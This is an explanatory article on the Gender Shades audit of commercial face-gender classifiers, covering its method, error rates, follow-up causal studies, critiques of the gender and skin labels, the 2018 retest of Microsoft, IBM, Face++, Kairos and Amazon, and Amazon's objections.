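# Gender Shades, the Algorithmic Justice League and facial recognition audits

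## How the project began and what face software does

Gender Shades is a study of commercial face software by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) sent 1,270 photographs of members of parliament to programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face "male" or "female". The worst of the three mislabelled 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women, while none mislabelled more than 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men.

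The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* reports that other works had cited the study more than 3,400 times by its fifth anniversary. Opponents of facial recognition had also used it in campaigns and in court by then. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini* credits it with having "galvanized the field of algorithmic auditing", which tests automated systems for faulty or unfair results. Neither source is neutral, since the League is Buolamwini's own organisation and the Oxford text is a biography of her. Still, few people on any side dispute that the study had a large influence, though they disagree about what it measured. Newspapers often wrongly reported it as a test of facial recognition.

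### Four tasks that share a name

Buolamwini (2017), in *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis from which the study grew, separated four tasks that people tend to lump together.

Face detection determines whether an image contains a face and where it is. Facebook does this when it draws a box around each face in an uploaded photo. Gender classification labels a detected face "male" or "female"; an advertising screen could use it to choose which product to show the person in front of it. Verification compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification searches many stored faces for a match. For example, a police officer might photograph a stranger and use a program to look for the same face in a database of wanted people.

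Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technologies*, reduced what face software does to three questions about an image: whether there is a face in it, what kind of face, and whose. Strictly speaking, only the third is facial recognition, which covers both verification and identification. Guessing an attribute such as gender or age is often called facial analysis, though usage varies. Buolamwini (2019), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, used facial analysis as a broader term that includes recognition. Amazon distinguished between the two when it disputed her results.

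The tasks also depend on one another. Software cannot classify or match a face it fails to detect, so a detector that works badly for some people undermines every later step for them. Recognition also needs a stored picture, and storing it (enrolment) can fail separately. Buolamwini's thesis describes an enrolment failure in New Zealand, where an automated passport system rejected the photo of a man of Asian descent because it registered his open eyes as closed.

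### Scores, thresholds and averages

A gender classifier learns from many photographs already labeled "male" or "female". For each new face, it computes a score, which some products report as a degree of "maleness" or "femaleness". Suppose the score runs from 0 (male) to 1 (female), with a cutoff of 0.5. A face that scores 0.93 gets the label "female" with a confidence of 0.93, while a face that scores 0.42 gets the label "male" with a confidence of only 0.58. If the program reports only the labels, the two answers look equally certain. The confidence is itself computed by the program, so a value of 0.58 does not guarantee that such answers are right 58 percent of the time.

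A confidence threshold is the score below which the user discards the software's answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a face whose label scores lower gets no label. Raising the threshold usually removes wrong answers but leaves more faces without an answer, and those faces may come mostly from one group. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold. In facial recognition, the score measures how similar two faces are, and the threshold is the similarity required for a match. If police lower it, they get more false matches but miss fewer true ones.

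Averages can hide a great deal. Take an invented test of 1,000 photographs:

| Group | Faces | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 33 | 3.3% |

The seller of this program can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 96.7 percent, although the program gets 30 percent of darker-skinned women wrong. Splitting the results by gender alone gives an error rate of 8.4 percent for women, and splitting them by skin type alone gives 10.5 percent for darker-skinned people. Both rates are far below 30 percent, which appears only when the results are split by gender and skin type together. If the test had contained 250 faces from each group, the same program would have scored 90.5 percent.

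Real test sets were lopsided in this way. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an estimate that LFW, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers treated as the gold standard for face recognition, was 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent white. The developers of one system reported 97.35 percent accuracy on it in 2014, with no breakdown by race or gender. Buolamwini got the idea of examining the categories in combination from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who had argued in 1989 that an analysis that considers race and gender separately can miss discrimination against Black women.

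### The white mask

Buolamwini came to the subject after software repeatedly failed to detect her face, beginning before the famous incident. Around 2011, as an undergraduate at Georgia Tech, she had to program a robot to play peekaboo. The robot's software did not detect her face, so she used her roommate's face to complete the assignment and, as she later told a TEDx audience, assumed that somebody else would solve the problem. Not long afterwards, a start-up in Hong Kong showed her a robot that ran the same software and worked for every visitor except her.

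In 2015 Joy Buolamwini took a course at the MIT Media Lab called Science Fabrication, in which students read science fiction and built something inspired by it. She made the Aspire Mirror, a sheet of half-silvered glass over a screen that laid an image, such as a lion, or a quotation over the viewer's reflection. To make the image follow the viewer's head, she added a webcam and face-tracking software from the internet, but the software kept losing track of her face. She said on the podcast Design Matters that she drew a face on her hand, which the program detected, and then reached for a white mask left over from Halloween. The program detected the mask before she had it fully on. It had no trouble tracking her lighter-skinned colleagues, and in an essay on Google Arts & Culture she recalls using a lighter-skinned volunteer to show the piece.

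A second project, UpBeat Walls, let people paint a wall by moving their faces. It reused the mirror's code and had the same fault. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* says her inquiry began with this project rather than the mirror, but the difference hardly matters because they shared code.

The mask story is weak evidence because one face and a cheap webcam cannot separate the effect of skin colour from that of lighting. Darker-skinned people also had trouble with UpBeat Walls, which makes skin colour a more likely explanation, but nobody counted the failures. The story is also about face detection, while the study it led to is about gender classification.

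After her TEDx talk in 2016, Buolamwini expected someone to check her claims, so she ran her own profile picture through several companies' programs. Most found no face, and those that did labelled her male. She decided to make this problem the subject of her master's thesis, although her supervisor, Ethan Zuckerman, thought a new topic halfway through a two-year degree might be better as a side project, and fellow students warned her that research on bias had gone badly for others. She submitted the thesis in August 2017.

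Gebru, then a graduate student at Stanford, supplied much of the expertise in computer vision. By the time the 2018 paper came out, she was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft, one of the three companies it tested. Inioluwa Deborah Raji first helped by checking the thesis's references, then led the follow-up study. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) examined what happens after an audit publicly names companies.

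### The Algorithmic Justice League and the "coded gaze"

Most accounts date the Algorithmic Justice League to 2016, and first-hand records support this. Buolamwini announced in the TEDx talk that she had launched it, and Georgia Tech's *The Algorithmic Justice League* (2016), a notice dated 23 December, links to her article of the same name. She had already called for an "Inclusive Code" movement in a May 2016 article, and that movement became the League. She says a bookshop talk by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, gave her the final nudge.

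That May article also introduced her term "the coded gaze". In the thesis she defines it as bias in artificial intelligence that can shut people out or lead to discrimination. She also argues more broadly that whatever people build will carry their values and priorities and, if nobody checks, their prejudices. By her definition, a system discriminates if it has unequal effects on different social groups, whether or not anyone intended them. Researchers can measure unequal error rates, but the broader view is harder to test because those rates do not show whose priorities, if anyone's, produced them.

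Early on, the League's website invited people to report bias, request audits and volunteer as testers, and Buolamwini proposed a "Selfies for Inclusion" campaign to collect more varied training photographs. The thesis divides the League's planned work into three parts: highlighting bias through films, talks and exhibitions; identifying it through research and tools for checking data and programs; and mitigating it by supplying better benchmarks and practices.

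Much of this assumed that more varied data would fix the software, but Buolamwini already pointed out in the thesis that an accurate classifier can do harm, for instance if a shop uses it to show women higher prices. The principles now listed in the Algorithmic Justice League's *Our Mission* give at least as much space to consent and oversight as to accuracy.

### What researchers knew before 2018

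In 2012, Brendan Klare and colleagues had already reported that face recognition systems of the kind US police used were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30 than for others.

The main evidence on gender classification came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government body that measures the accuracy of such programs. Its 2015 report, by Mei Ngan and Patrick Grother, covered algorithms that developers had volunteered for testing. They were less accurate on women than on men, and their accuracy on women fell further after age thirty. The report contained little evidence about race because it used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of the countries was in Africa or the Caribbean. Brazil was included, but Buolamwini doubted that this helped, because the pictures were visa photographs and white Brazilians were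 the most likely to hold visas. An earlier study by Farinella and Dugelay had found that ethnicity made no difference to gender classification, but its only categories were "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". As far as Buolamwini could tell, nobody had measured the accuracy of gender classification by gender and skin type together.

*The Perpetual Line-Up*, which Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle of Georgetown Law published in October 2016, examined how police use face recognition rather than how accurate it is. After a year's investigation across 100 police departments, they estimated that 117 million American adults, about half the total, were in face recognition networks that police could search. In such searches, officers compare a suspect's photo with mugshots and driver's licence pictures, according to Harvard University. *The Perpetual Line-Up* also found that African Americans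 were more likely than others to face such a search. Together with Klare's results, this meant that police were searching most often for people on whom the software was least reliable. Buolamwini has said that her trouble with the mirror did not seem urgent until she read this report.

### Testing a program from outside

Gender Shades was a black-box audit, a test in which the auditor can see a system's inputs and outputs but not its code or training data. The auditor collects photographs she already has correct labels for and sends them to the company's API, the interface through which any paying developer submits images and receives results. Then she compares the results with her labels and counts the errors for each group.

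Outsiders use black-box audits mostly because they have no better option. NIST could test only what developers chose to submit. The companies in the 2018 study did not document whether their "gender" labels referred to biological sex or to gender identity. Buolamwini told Congress in 2019 that no rule required anyone to publish performance figures for the recognition systems police used. A black-box audit needs no cooperation from the seller, and it tests the product that customers get. It also lets the auditor choose the test photographs instead of the company, which matters because that choice greatly affected the invented score above.

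The method has limits. It can show how often one version of a program errs on one set of photographs, and on whom, but not why. Unbalanced training data is one possible cause. Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings expose lighter skin better, so some of the fault may also lie in the photographs. The auditor's labels can be wrong too. There is also no agreed standard for audits. In 2022, four years after Gender Shades, the Algorithmic Justice League still described algorithmic audits as "poorly defined".

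## How the 2018 test worked and what it found

### Choosing the faces

Buolamwini and Gebru needed many photographs of darker-skinned women to report an error rate for them, and the first two collections they examined had too few. NIST had released IJB-A in 2015 as a deliberately diverse set of 500 public figures. Adience, a gender classification benchmark, had 2,194 people whose pictures were clear enough to label. One of the two researchers assigned each person a skin type from a single image. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A and 86.2 percent of Adience. IJB-A contained only about 22 darker-skinned women, so one mistake would have changed their error rate by more than four percentage points. Adience had about 160, in photographs with widely varying pose and lighting.

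They therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Parliamentarians are public figures with known names, and governments post their pictures under permissive licences. They chose countries with many women in parliament and, between them, both ends of the range of skin colour. Rwanda had the highest share of women in parliament in the world, and Senegal and South Africa were the next highest-ranking African countries. Nordic countries also ranked in the top ten, so Iceland, Finland and Sweden were included for lighter skin. South Africa (437 faces) and Sweden (349) supplied well over half the photographs, while Rwanda supplied 75 and Iceland 63.

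This choice meant that the darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women mostly came from different regions. About 263 of the 271 darker-skinned women sat in African parliaments, and about 269 of the 296 lighter-skinned women sat in Nordic ones. Any other differences between African and Nordic portraits, such as hairstyles or cameras, are therefore also differences between the two groups of women.

The portraits were an easy test, with people facing the camera in steady light. Buolamwini and Gebru called them an "optimistic sample" and expected higher error rates on everyday pictures.

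### Labels and queries

Three annotators, including both researchers, labelled each parliamentarian's gender from their name, title (such as Mr or Ms) and appearance in the photograph. They also estimated skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge how skin reacts to sun and its risk of cancer. A surgical dermatologist, Helen Raynham, then supplied the definitive skin labels. A proper Fitzpatrick assessment requires a questionnaire and an instrument that measures how much light the skin reflects. An estimate from a portrait can easily be one type off, so the researchers pooled types I to III as "lighter" (681 people) and IV to VI as "darker" (589).

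In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through three APIs: Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Face++. They chose Microsoft and IBM because both were large sellers with public demonstrations, and left out Google because it offered no gender classifier. They added Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each did better on their own populations, and they wanted to see whether gender classification followed the same pattern.

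The companies' documentation did not report accuracy on any standard gender benchmark or describe the training data. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a gender label. IBM also returned a confidence score, which was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. None of the three let customers adjust the cutoff between "male" and "female".

### The error rates

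Each figure below is the share of a subgroup that received the wrong label. The last column is the error gap in percentage points.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 20.8 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 33.8 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 34.4 |

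All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, but their results for darker-skinned men differed. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, while IBM's program got one darker-skinned man in eight wrong.

IBM's program mislabelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women, 38 of the 318 darker-skinned men, 21 of the 296 lighter-skinned women and 1 of the 385 lighter-skinned men. That makes 154 mistakes in 1,270 photographs, or 12.1 percent. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the people in the test but 61 percent of those mislabelled.

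Anyone who checks these numbers against the original paper will hit a snag. The paper defines the error rate as one minus "PPV", or positive predictive value. That term, also known as precision, normally means the share of "female" labels that are correct. The share of women who get the label "female" is the true positive rate, or TPR, which the paper lists in a separate row. The head counts show that the two names have changed places. IBM's program labelled 177 darker-skinned women correctly and also gave the label "female" to 38 darker-skinned men, so:

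- share of darker-skinned women labelled correctly: 177 / 271 = 65.3%, which the paper prints as "PPV";
- share of "female" labels on darker faces that were correct: 177 / (177 + 38) = 82.3%, which the paper prints as "TPR".

The slip doesn't affect the error rates, because they measure the share of each subgroup that was labeled wrongly, as a reader would assume.

One cell of the table looks wrong, though. It gives Face++ an error rate of 6.0 percent on lighter-skinned women, or about 18 mistakes. But the paper also gives Face++ an error rate of 4.7 percent on all 681 lighter-skinned people, or 32 mistakes, and only 3 of those can have been on men. That leaves 29 mistakes on women, a rate of 9.8 percent. The overall error rate of 10.0 percent also fits 29 better than 18. With either figure, Face++ still had a higher error rate on darker-skinned women.

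### South Africa as a check on picture quality

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose, so poor photographs might have caused the programs' errors. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at the portraits from South Africa, whose parliament had photographed lighter- and darker-skinned members in much the same way and at a resolution comparable to the European pictures.

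The pattern held among the South African subjects. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody in the other subgroups. Face++ mislabelled 36.0 percent of the darker-skinned women and IBM 33.1 percent, while neither had an error rate above 6 percent for any other subgroup. Gender Shades concluded that differences in image quality between countries could not fully account for the disparity.

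Only about 27 of the 437 faces in the check were lighter-skinned women, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the programs were on that group. All three programs labelled all 27 correctly, but a program with a true error rate of 10 percent would do so about one time in seventeen. The results do make it very unlikely that the programs were equally accurate on lighter- and darker-skinned women, since at Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women, one would expect six mistakes among 27 faces. However, the comparison cannot rule out the possibility that the camera exposed lighter skin better, even within the same parliament.

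### Is skin colour the cause?

A black-box audit cannot show why a program fails, so Buolamwini and Gebru were cautious about the cause. They wrote that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that the training photographs had underrepresented. Two later teams, both with ties to companies whose products Buolamwini audited, tried to separate these possibilities.

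In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM Research tested the version of IBM's classifier on sale in August 2018. Because of the PPB's terms of use, they assembled a near-copy of it with 1,204 portraits. The classifier still misclassified 17.5 percent of darker-skinned women, compared with 1.5 percent of lighter-skinned women.

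They then lightened or darkened the faces by changing only the brightness, since skin in these portraits varied mainly in brightness and hardly at all in hue. One method shifted the brightness by a fixed amount. A slower, more realistic method adjusted the whole spread of light and dark tones to match a target. Most scores barely changed. Lightening the faces of 212 darker-skinned women corrected 5 errors with the simple method and 9 with the realistic one. Darkening the faces of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the simple method and 2 with the realistic one. The team concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect.

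That is fair as a share of all 212 women. But by the team's count, the program had misclassified only 33 of them, and nine corrections amount to more than a quarter of those errors. Skin brightness was a small part of the problem in this experiment, though perhaps not a negligible one.

Hair was the next suspect, since 29 of those 33 women had short hair. The classifier's accuracy on women split like this:

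| Hair | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72 percent, against 46 percent of the lighter-skinned), but the program did worse on darker-skinned women at either hair length. These figures imply that if darker-skinned women had worn their hair long as often as lighter-skinned women did, the program's accuracy on them would have risen by about four points, compared with a gap of about fifteen. The team also trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair, and the gap persisted. In one version, accuracy was 82.5 percent for darker-skinned women and 97.6 percent for lighter-skinned women. Hair therefore cannot explain the whole gap, though results from classifiers trained without hair don't measure how much IBM's product relied on it.

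Finally, Muthukumar and colleagues searched for the smallest part of each picture that was enough to produce the right label. For women it was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with what looked like makeup, and for men it was the nose and forehead. They suspected that the software had learned to recognize women from photographs of celebrities wearing makeup. This result is tentative, because they couldn't examine the inside of IBM's product and instead used a simple network of their own, which misclassified nearly 30 percent of darker-skinned women.

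Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, objected to testing with photographs of real people at all. Among parliamentarians, hair length, skin colour and gender are correlated, so counting cannot fully separate them. The team, most of whom worked at least partly for Amazon Web Services, used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight faces. Within a set, the faces differed in skin colour, hair length and gender and were otherwise as alike as the generator could make them. Five annotators rated each feature of each face, and the team treated the annotators' perception of gender as the correct answer. After discarding unrealistic, ambiguous and young faces, they had 5,335 images.

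They trained two classifiers, one on the celebrity collection CelebA and the other on FairFace, which is balanced by race. Both did significantly worse on darker-skinned women in a copy of the PPB. The FairFace result counts against the idea that racially balanced training data is enough to fix the problem. On the generated faces, however, skin colour had a negligible effect. Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and makeup all mattered, and the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair, whatever their skin colour.

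The generator sometimes changed features it was not meant to change. When it lengthened a man's hair, it often added a beard, which may explain why long hair did not raise the error rate for men. When it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings. Balakrishnan and colleagues pointed out that a classifier could use the earrings as a clue, which would make it look more accurate on dark-skinned women than it is. They had not recorded earrings, so they could not correct for them. They also did not test any commercial products. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, applied a similar method to three research models for matching faces and did find lower accuracy for Black and East Asian faces.

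The two teams disagree about hair but agree that changing only the colour of a face rarely changes the label. This is evidence against the most literal reading of Gender Shades, that the programs failed because of dark pigment. The disparity remains, and a wrong label affects a darker-skinned woman in the same way whether her skin colour, hair or cheekbones caused it.

The cause matters more to anyone fixing the software. Balakrishnan and colleagues would add pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data, while Muthukumar and colleagues would diversify the data by ethnicity, profession, culture and income. Neither team could examine what Microsoft, IBM or Face++ had trained on in 2017, so their explanations for those error rates remain conjecture.

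### Objections to the labels

The error rates also depended on the PPB's gender labels, which were based on whether a person appeared to be a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru called the companies' use of two gender categories "reductionist" and noted that it ignored transgender people.

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Os Keyes (2018) checked 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition for three assumptions: that there are only two genders, that a person's gender never changes, and that it is visible in the body. According to Vice, more than 90 percent of the papers treated gender as binary, more than 70 percent treated it as unchangeable, and over 80 percent of those specifically about gender treated it as purely physical. Keyes argued that software built on these assumptions excludes trans people by design and puts them at risk where it controls access. One proposed use was an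 alarm that would sound when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a bathroom.

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested the objection in *How Computers See Gender*. They collected 2,450 Instagram portraits that people had posted with one of seven gender hashtags, 350 for each, including #transman, #transwoman and #nonbinary. They ran the pictures through five commercial services, all of which except Google's had a gender classifier. The classifiers did worse on transgender people and never labelled a non-binary person correctly, because they had no non-binary label. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), the team wanted companies to drop gender classification and describe visible features instead, such as "long hair".

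None of this changes the PPB results much. Parliamentarians have public names and titles, and a few labels that did not match someone's identity could hardly produce a gap of 20 or 30 points. The objection is to the task itself, because even a program that scored perfectly on the PPB could only label people male or female.

The skin labels are a weaker point of the measurement. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the Fitzpatrick scale leans towards lighter skin: three of its six types apply to people perceived as white, and the other three cover everyone else. Summarizing criticism of the scale in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) notes that it was designed to describe how mostly white populations react to sunlight. People with darker skin find it less inclusive than other scales, and it misses differences in hue. Many researchers now prefer the Monk Skin Tone scale,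 which has ten tones and describes how skin looks.

Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, still prefer the scale for audits because dermatologists defined it carefully and because ten shades make it hard to separate groups. But their three non-expert labellers could hardly tell types III and IV apart, and the team merged them. The PPB divides "lighter" from "darker" between those two types, so a one-step labelling mistake changes a person's group only if it crosses that border.

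Raters still disagree about skin tone when they use a finer scale. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had people sort 1,000 faces into the ten tones of the Monk scale. The raters chose the same tone only 38.8 percent of the time, although 88 percent of their answers were within one step of each other.

Mislabeled skin types near the border between lighter and darker probably had little effect on the PPB results. Buolamwini and Gebru picked countries from opposite ends of the skin-type scale, which reduced the number of faces near the border, and a dermatologist assigned the final labels. Random mistakes at the border would also mix the two groups and make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

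### How far the 2017 figures still apply

The table no longer describes the products on sale. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had roughly halved by August 2018 on Muthukumar's copy of the PPB. Buolamwini and Raji retested all three companies that year and found much smaller gaps at each. IBM and Microsoft have since withdrawn their gender classifiers.

Results for women in general also improved, at least on some pictures. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) reproduces figures from Scheuerman's study in which four services correctly labelled between 95.1 and 100 percent of the #woman portraits in 2019. Those figures are not comparable with the 2017 ones because they come from Instagram pictures and combine women of every skin type.

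Newer tests show that some systems are still less accurate for women. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested how well four general-purpose AI models labelled faces, with 120 faces in each group. On one collection, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 94.2 percent of women and 99.2 percent of men, a difference of six faces. Gemma 3n, a smaller Google model, did slightly better on women than on men. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal scored 95.4 percent overall on that collection but 48.8 percent on another, about the rate expected from guessing. These percentages do not separate darker-skinned from lighter-skinned women, so they cannot show whether accuracy for darker-skinned women, the subgroup at the centre of the 2018 paper, now matches that for other groups.

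*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers made specifically for faces (InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace) on computer-generated faces. They mislabelled women more often than men, even when the prompt had given the person no particular trait. The disparity grew when the prompt included negative traits such as "unintelligent". It is unclear how far these results apply to photographs of real people.

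The Algorithmic Justice League no longer gives out the original 1,270 portraits, which researchers would need to repeat the test on today's products. It says the EU's data protection law (GDPR) now protects many of the images, even though they were public when Buolamwini collected them. For the study's fifth anniversary, the League announced a dataset, GS5-API-Results, containing the answers the three companies' programs returned in 2017. Researchers should be able to use it to recount the errors and perhaps settle the doubtful Face++ figure, but not to test a new program or judge hair, lighting and skin type for themselves. For that they need a substitute collection, such as the copies Muthukumar's and Balakrishnan's teams made. They then cannot be sure whether a changed error rate comes from the software or the faces.

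## Naming the companies, testing again and the dispute with Amazon

### A procedure from computer security

Buolamwini and Gebru disclosed unequal error rates the way security researchers usually disclose software flaws. Under this practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, researchers tell a program's maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ with the company names removed so that no firm would learn its rivals' results. The names became public on 9 February 2018, when the New York Times reported the study. Buolamwini presented it at a conference on 24 February. IBM had released a new version of its classifier the day before, and she presented the new version's results as well.

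Several earlier auditors had hidden the companies' names or tested only one company. Anonymous results don't show customers and reporters which company to press, and testing one company doesn't show how it compares with its competitors. In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji argued that naming several rivals at once would create competitive pressure, because once one company fixed its product, the others would look worse. They also counted the auditors' independence as a strength, though Gebru was working at Microsoft when *Gender Shades* came out.

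### The retest of August 2018

On 21 August 2018, Buolamwini and Raji ran the same parliamentary portraits through the three programs again. They also tested Rekognition, which Amazon was promoting to police, and a program from Kairos, a small company whose founder had responded publicly to the first study.

| Product | Darker women mislabelled, 2017 | Darker women mislabelled, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 | Error gap, 2018 |
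|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5% | no test | 22.5 |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4% | no test | 31.37 |

(The 2017 gap for Face++ is a tenth of a point lower here than in the 2018 paper's rounded figures.)

Amazon's program mislabelled 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women but none of the lighter-skinned men. Kairos also made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Amazon made about 110 mistakes in all and was right for 91.3 percent of the portraits. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools* (2018), Jung, An and colleagues tested Amazon, Microsoft, Face++ and IBM on other photographs and found gender accuracy above 90 percent for all except IBM.

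The auditors left out any portrait in which a program found no face. This seems to have made a small difference to Microsoft's result. Four mistakes among all 271 darker-skinned women would be an error rate of 1.48 percent, but the published rate of 1.52 percent fits four mistakes among 263 or 264. Microsoft's program therefore probably found no face in seven or eight of the portraits. Counting those as failures would raise its error rate to a little over 4 percent, still far below the 2017 figure.

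### Did naming the companies cause the gains?

The timing suggests that naming the companies helped. IBM's update came 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft's after 189 and Face++'s after 190. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Ruchir Puri, the chief scientist of IBM Research, told O'Brien (2019), in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*, that he had answered Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away". The two companies that the first study had not named performed about as badly in August 2018 as the named ones had in 2017.

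That last comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody had run Amazon's or Kairos's program on these portraits in 2017, so both may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Buolamwini and Raji acknowledged that they could draw no conclusion about the rate of improvement. Nor did the companies that gave the study more attention consistently do better. IBM was the quickest to respond but kept by far the largest gap of the three. Face++ said almost nothing in the English-language press, yet cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by 30 percentage points. It released its update one day after Microsoft's, too soon to be a reaction to it. IBM and Microsoft said they took the study seriously, and it very likely sped up their repairs, but five products are too few to show how much improvement would have happened without it.

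Another possibility is that the companies had fitted their products to this particular test. They did not have the auditors' photographs, but the 2018 paper described how to assemble them. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) provide the best check in *Saving Face*. In October 2019 they tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had included, on 20 photographs each of 80 celebrities. In gender classification, the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai. Each subgroup had 400 photographs, so Microsoft's gap is equivalent to one photograph and Amazon's to two.

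So the gains carried over to new faces, which weakens the suspicion but doesn't remove it, because the celebrity pictures came from a public collection that any company could have trained on. Amazon's good result also doesn't show that publicity worked on Amazon, which had announced a major update in November 2018, two months before the retest appeared. According to O'Brien, Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018. It is unknown whether her email had anything to do with the update.

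A more serious worry, raised by Raji and colleagues, is that companies may fix only the task on which someone has publicly embarrassed them. When the programs guessed age, with eight years' leeway, the accuracy gap between subgroups was 29.47 percentage points for Microsoft and 29.10 for Amazon, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. This is thin evidence, because the researchers had no earlier age results for comparison and the celebrities' ages differed between subgroups, with the lighter-skinned women averaging 32 and the darker-skinned men 41.

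### Side effects

IBM responded to the criticism partly by building a new collection of faces. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) described it in *Diversity in Faces*, which cited Gender Shades among the evidence that skewed data produces biased software. The audit's criticism that datasets contained too few dark faces had given IBM a reason to collect more of them. The researchers took almost a million faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and described each one with ten sets of measurements, such as the distances between facial features, skin colour and a computer's guess at age and gender. Many of the photographers had published their pictures under licences that allow reuse but, as Raji and colleagues objected, neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to the photographs' use in a dataset for face recognition.

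The auditors ran into the same problem. Their celebrity source was 82 percent white and 7 percent Black, so filling equal subgroups made Black celebrities' pictures twice as likely to end up in the test. None of the 80 celebrities used had consented.

Some companies also became harder to audit. IBM removed facial recognition from its public API in September 2019, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall. This kept some developers away from faulty products, but paying corporate customers might still be using them, and outsiders could no longer easily check. Raji and colleagues concluded that a bad audit result is a good reason to stop a product, but a good result is not enough to approve it. Several bills then before the US Congress would have treated audits as a form of certification, which the researchers thought was a mistake.

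### Amazon's objections and the replies

Amazon responded much more negatively to the retest than IBM had to the original study. A day after the retest made the news, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), replied in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Michael Punke, AWS's head of public policy, defended Rekognition in *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made several of the same points in *Note to Press*, which was mainly an attack on the newspapers.

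Wood's first complaint was that the auditors had tested facial analysis and drawn conclusions about facial recognition. He called the two features "completely different" in their technology and training data. ITIF added that police do not use software to determine the gender of people they meet.

They had a point, because the 31 percent is not the share of darker-skinned women whom Rekognition would confuse with a suspect, and many readers of the news coverage must have taken it that way. The auditors had invited the confusion by writing that they meant to expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". Buolamwini replied that both features depend on detecting a face first and that police can use gender to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written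 Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, later pointed Congress to a report in The Intercept that IBM had given New York police a tool for searching video by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair. This example shows police using software that guesses traits, although it does not involve gender classification.

The dispute also concerned confidence thresholds. Amazon recommended that police discard any match with a confidence below 99 percent, and its documentation gave the same advice for labels that could harm someone. The auditors had instead taken whichever gender label scored higher. Wood said that results at the recommended threshold were "much different".

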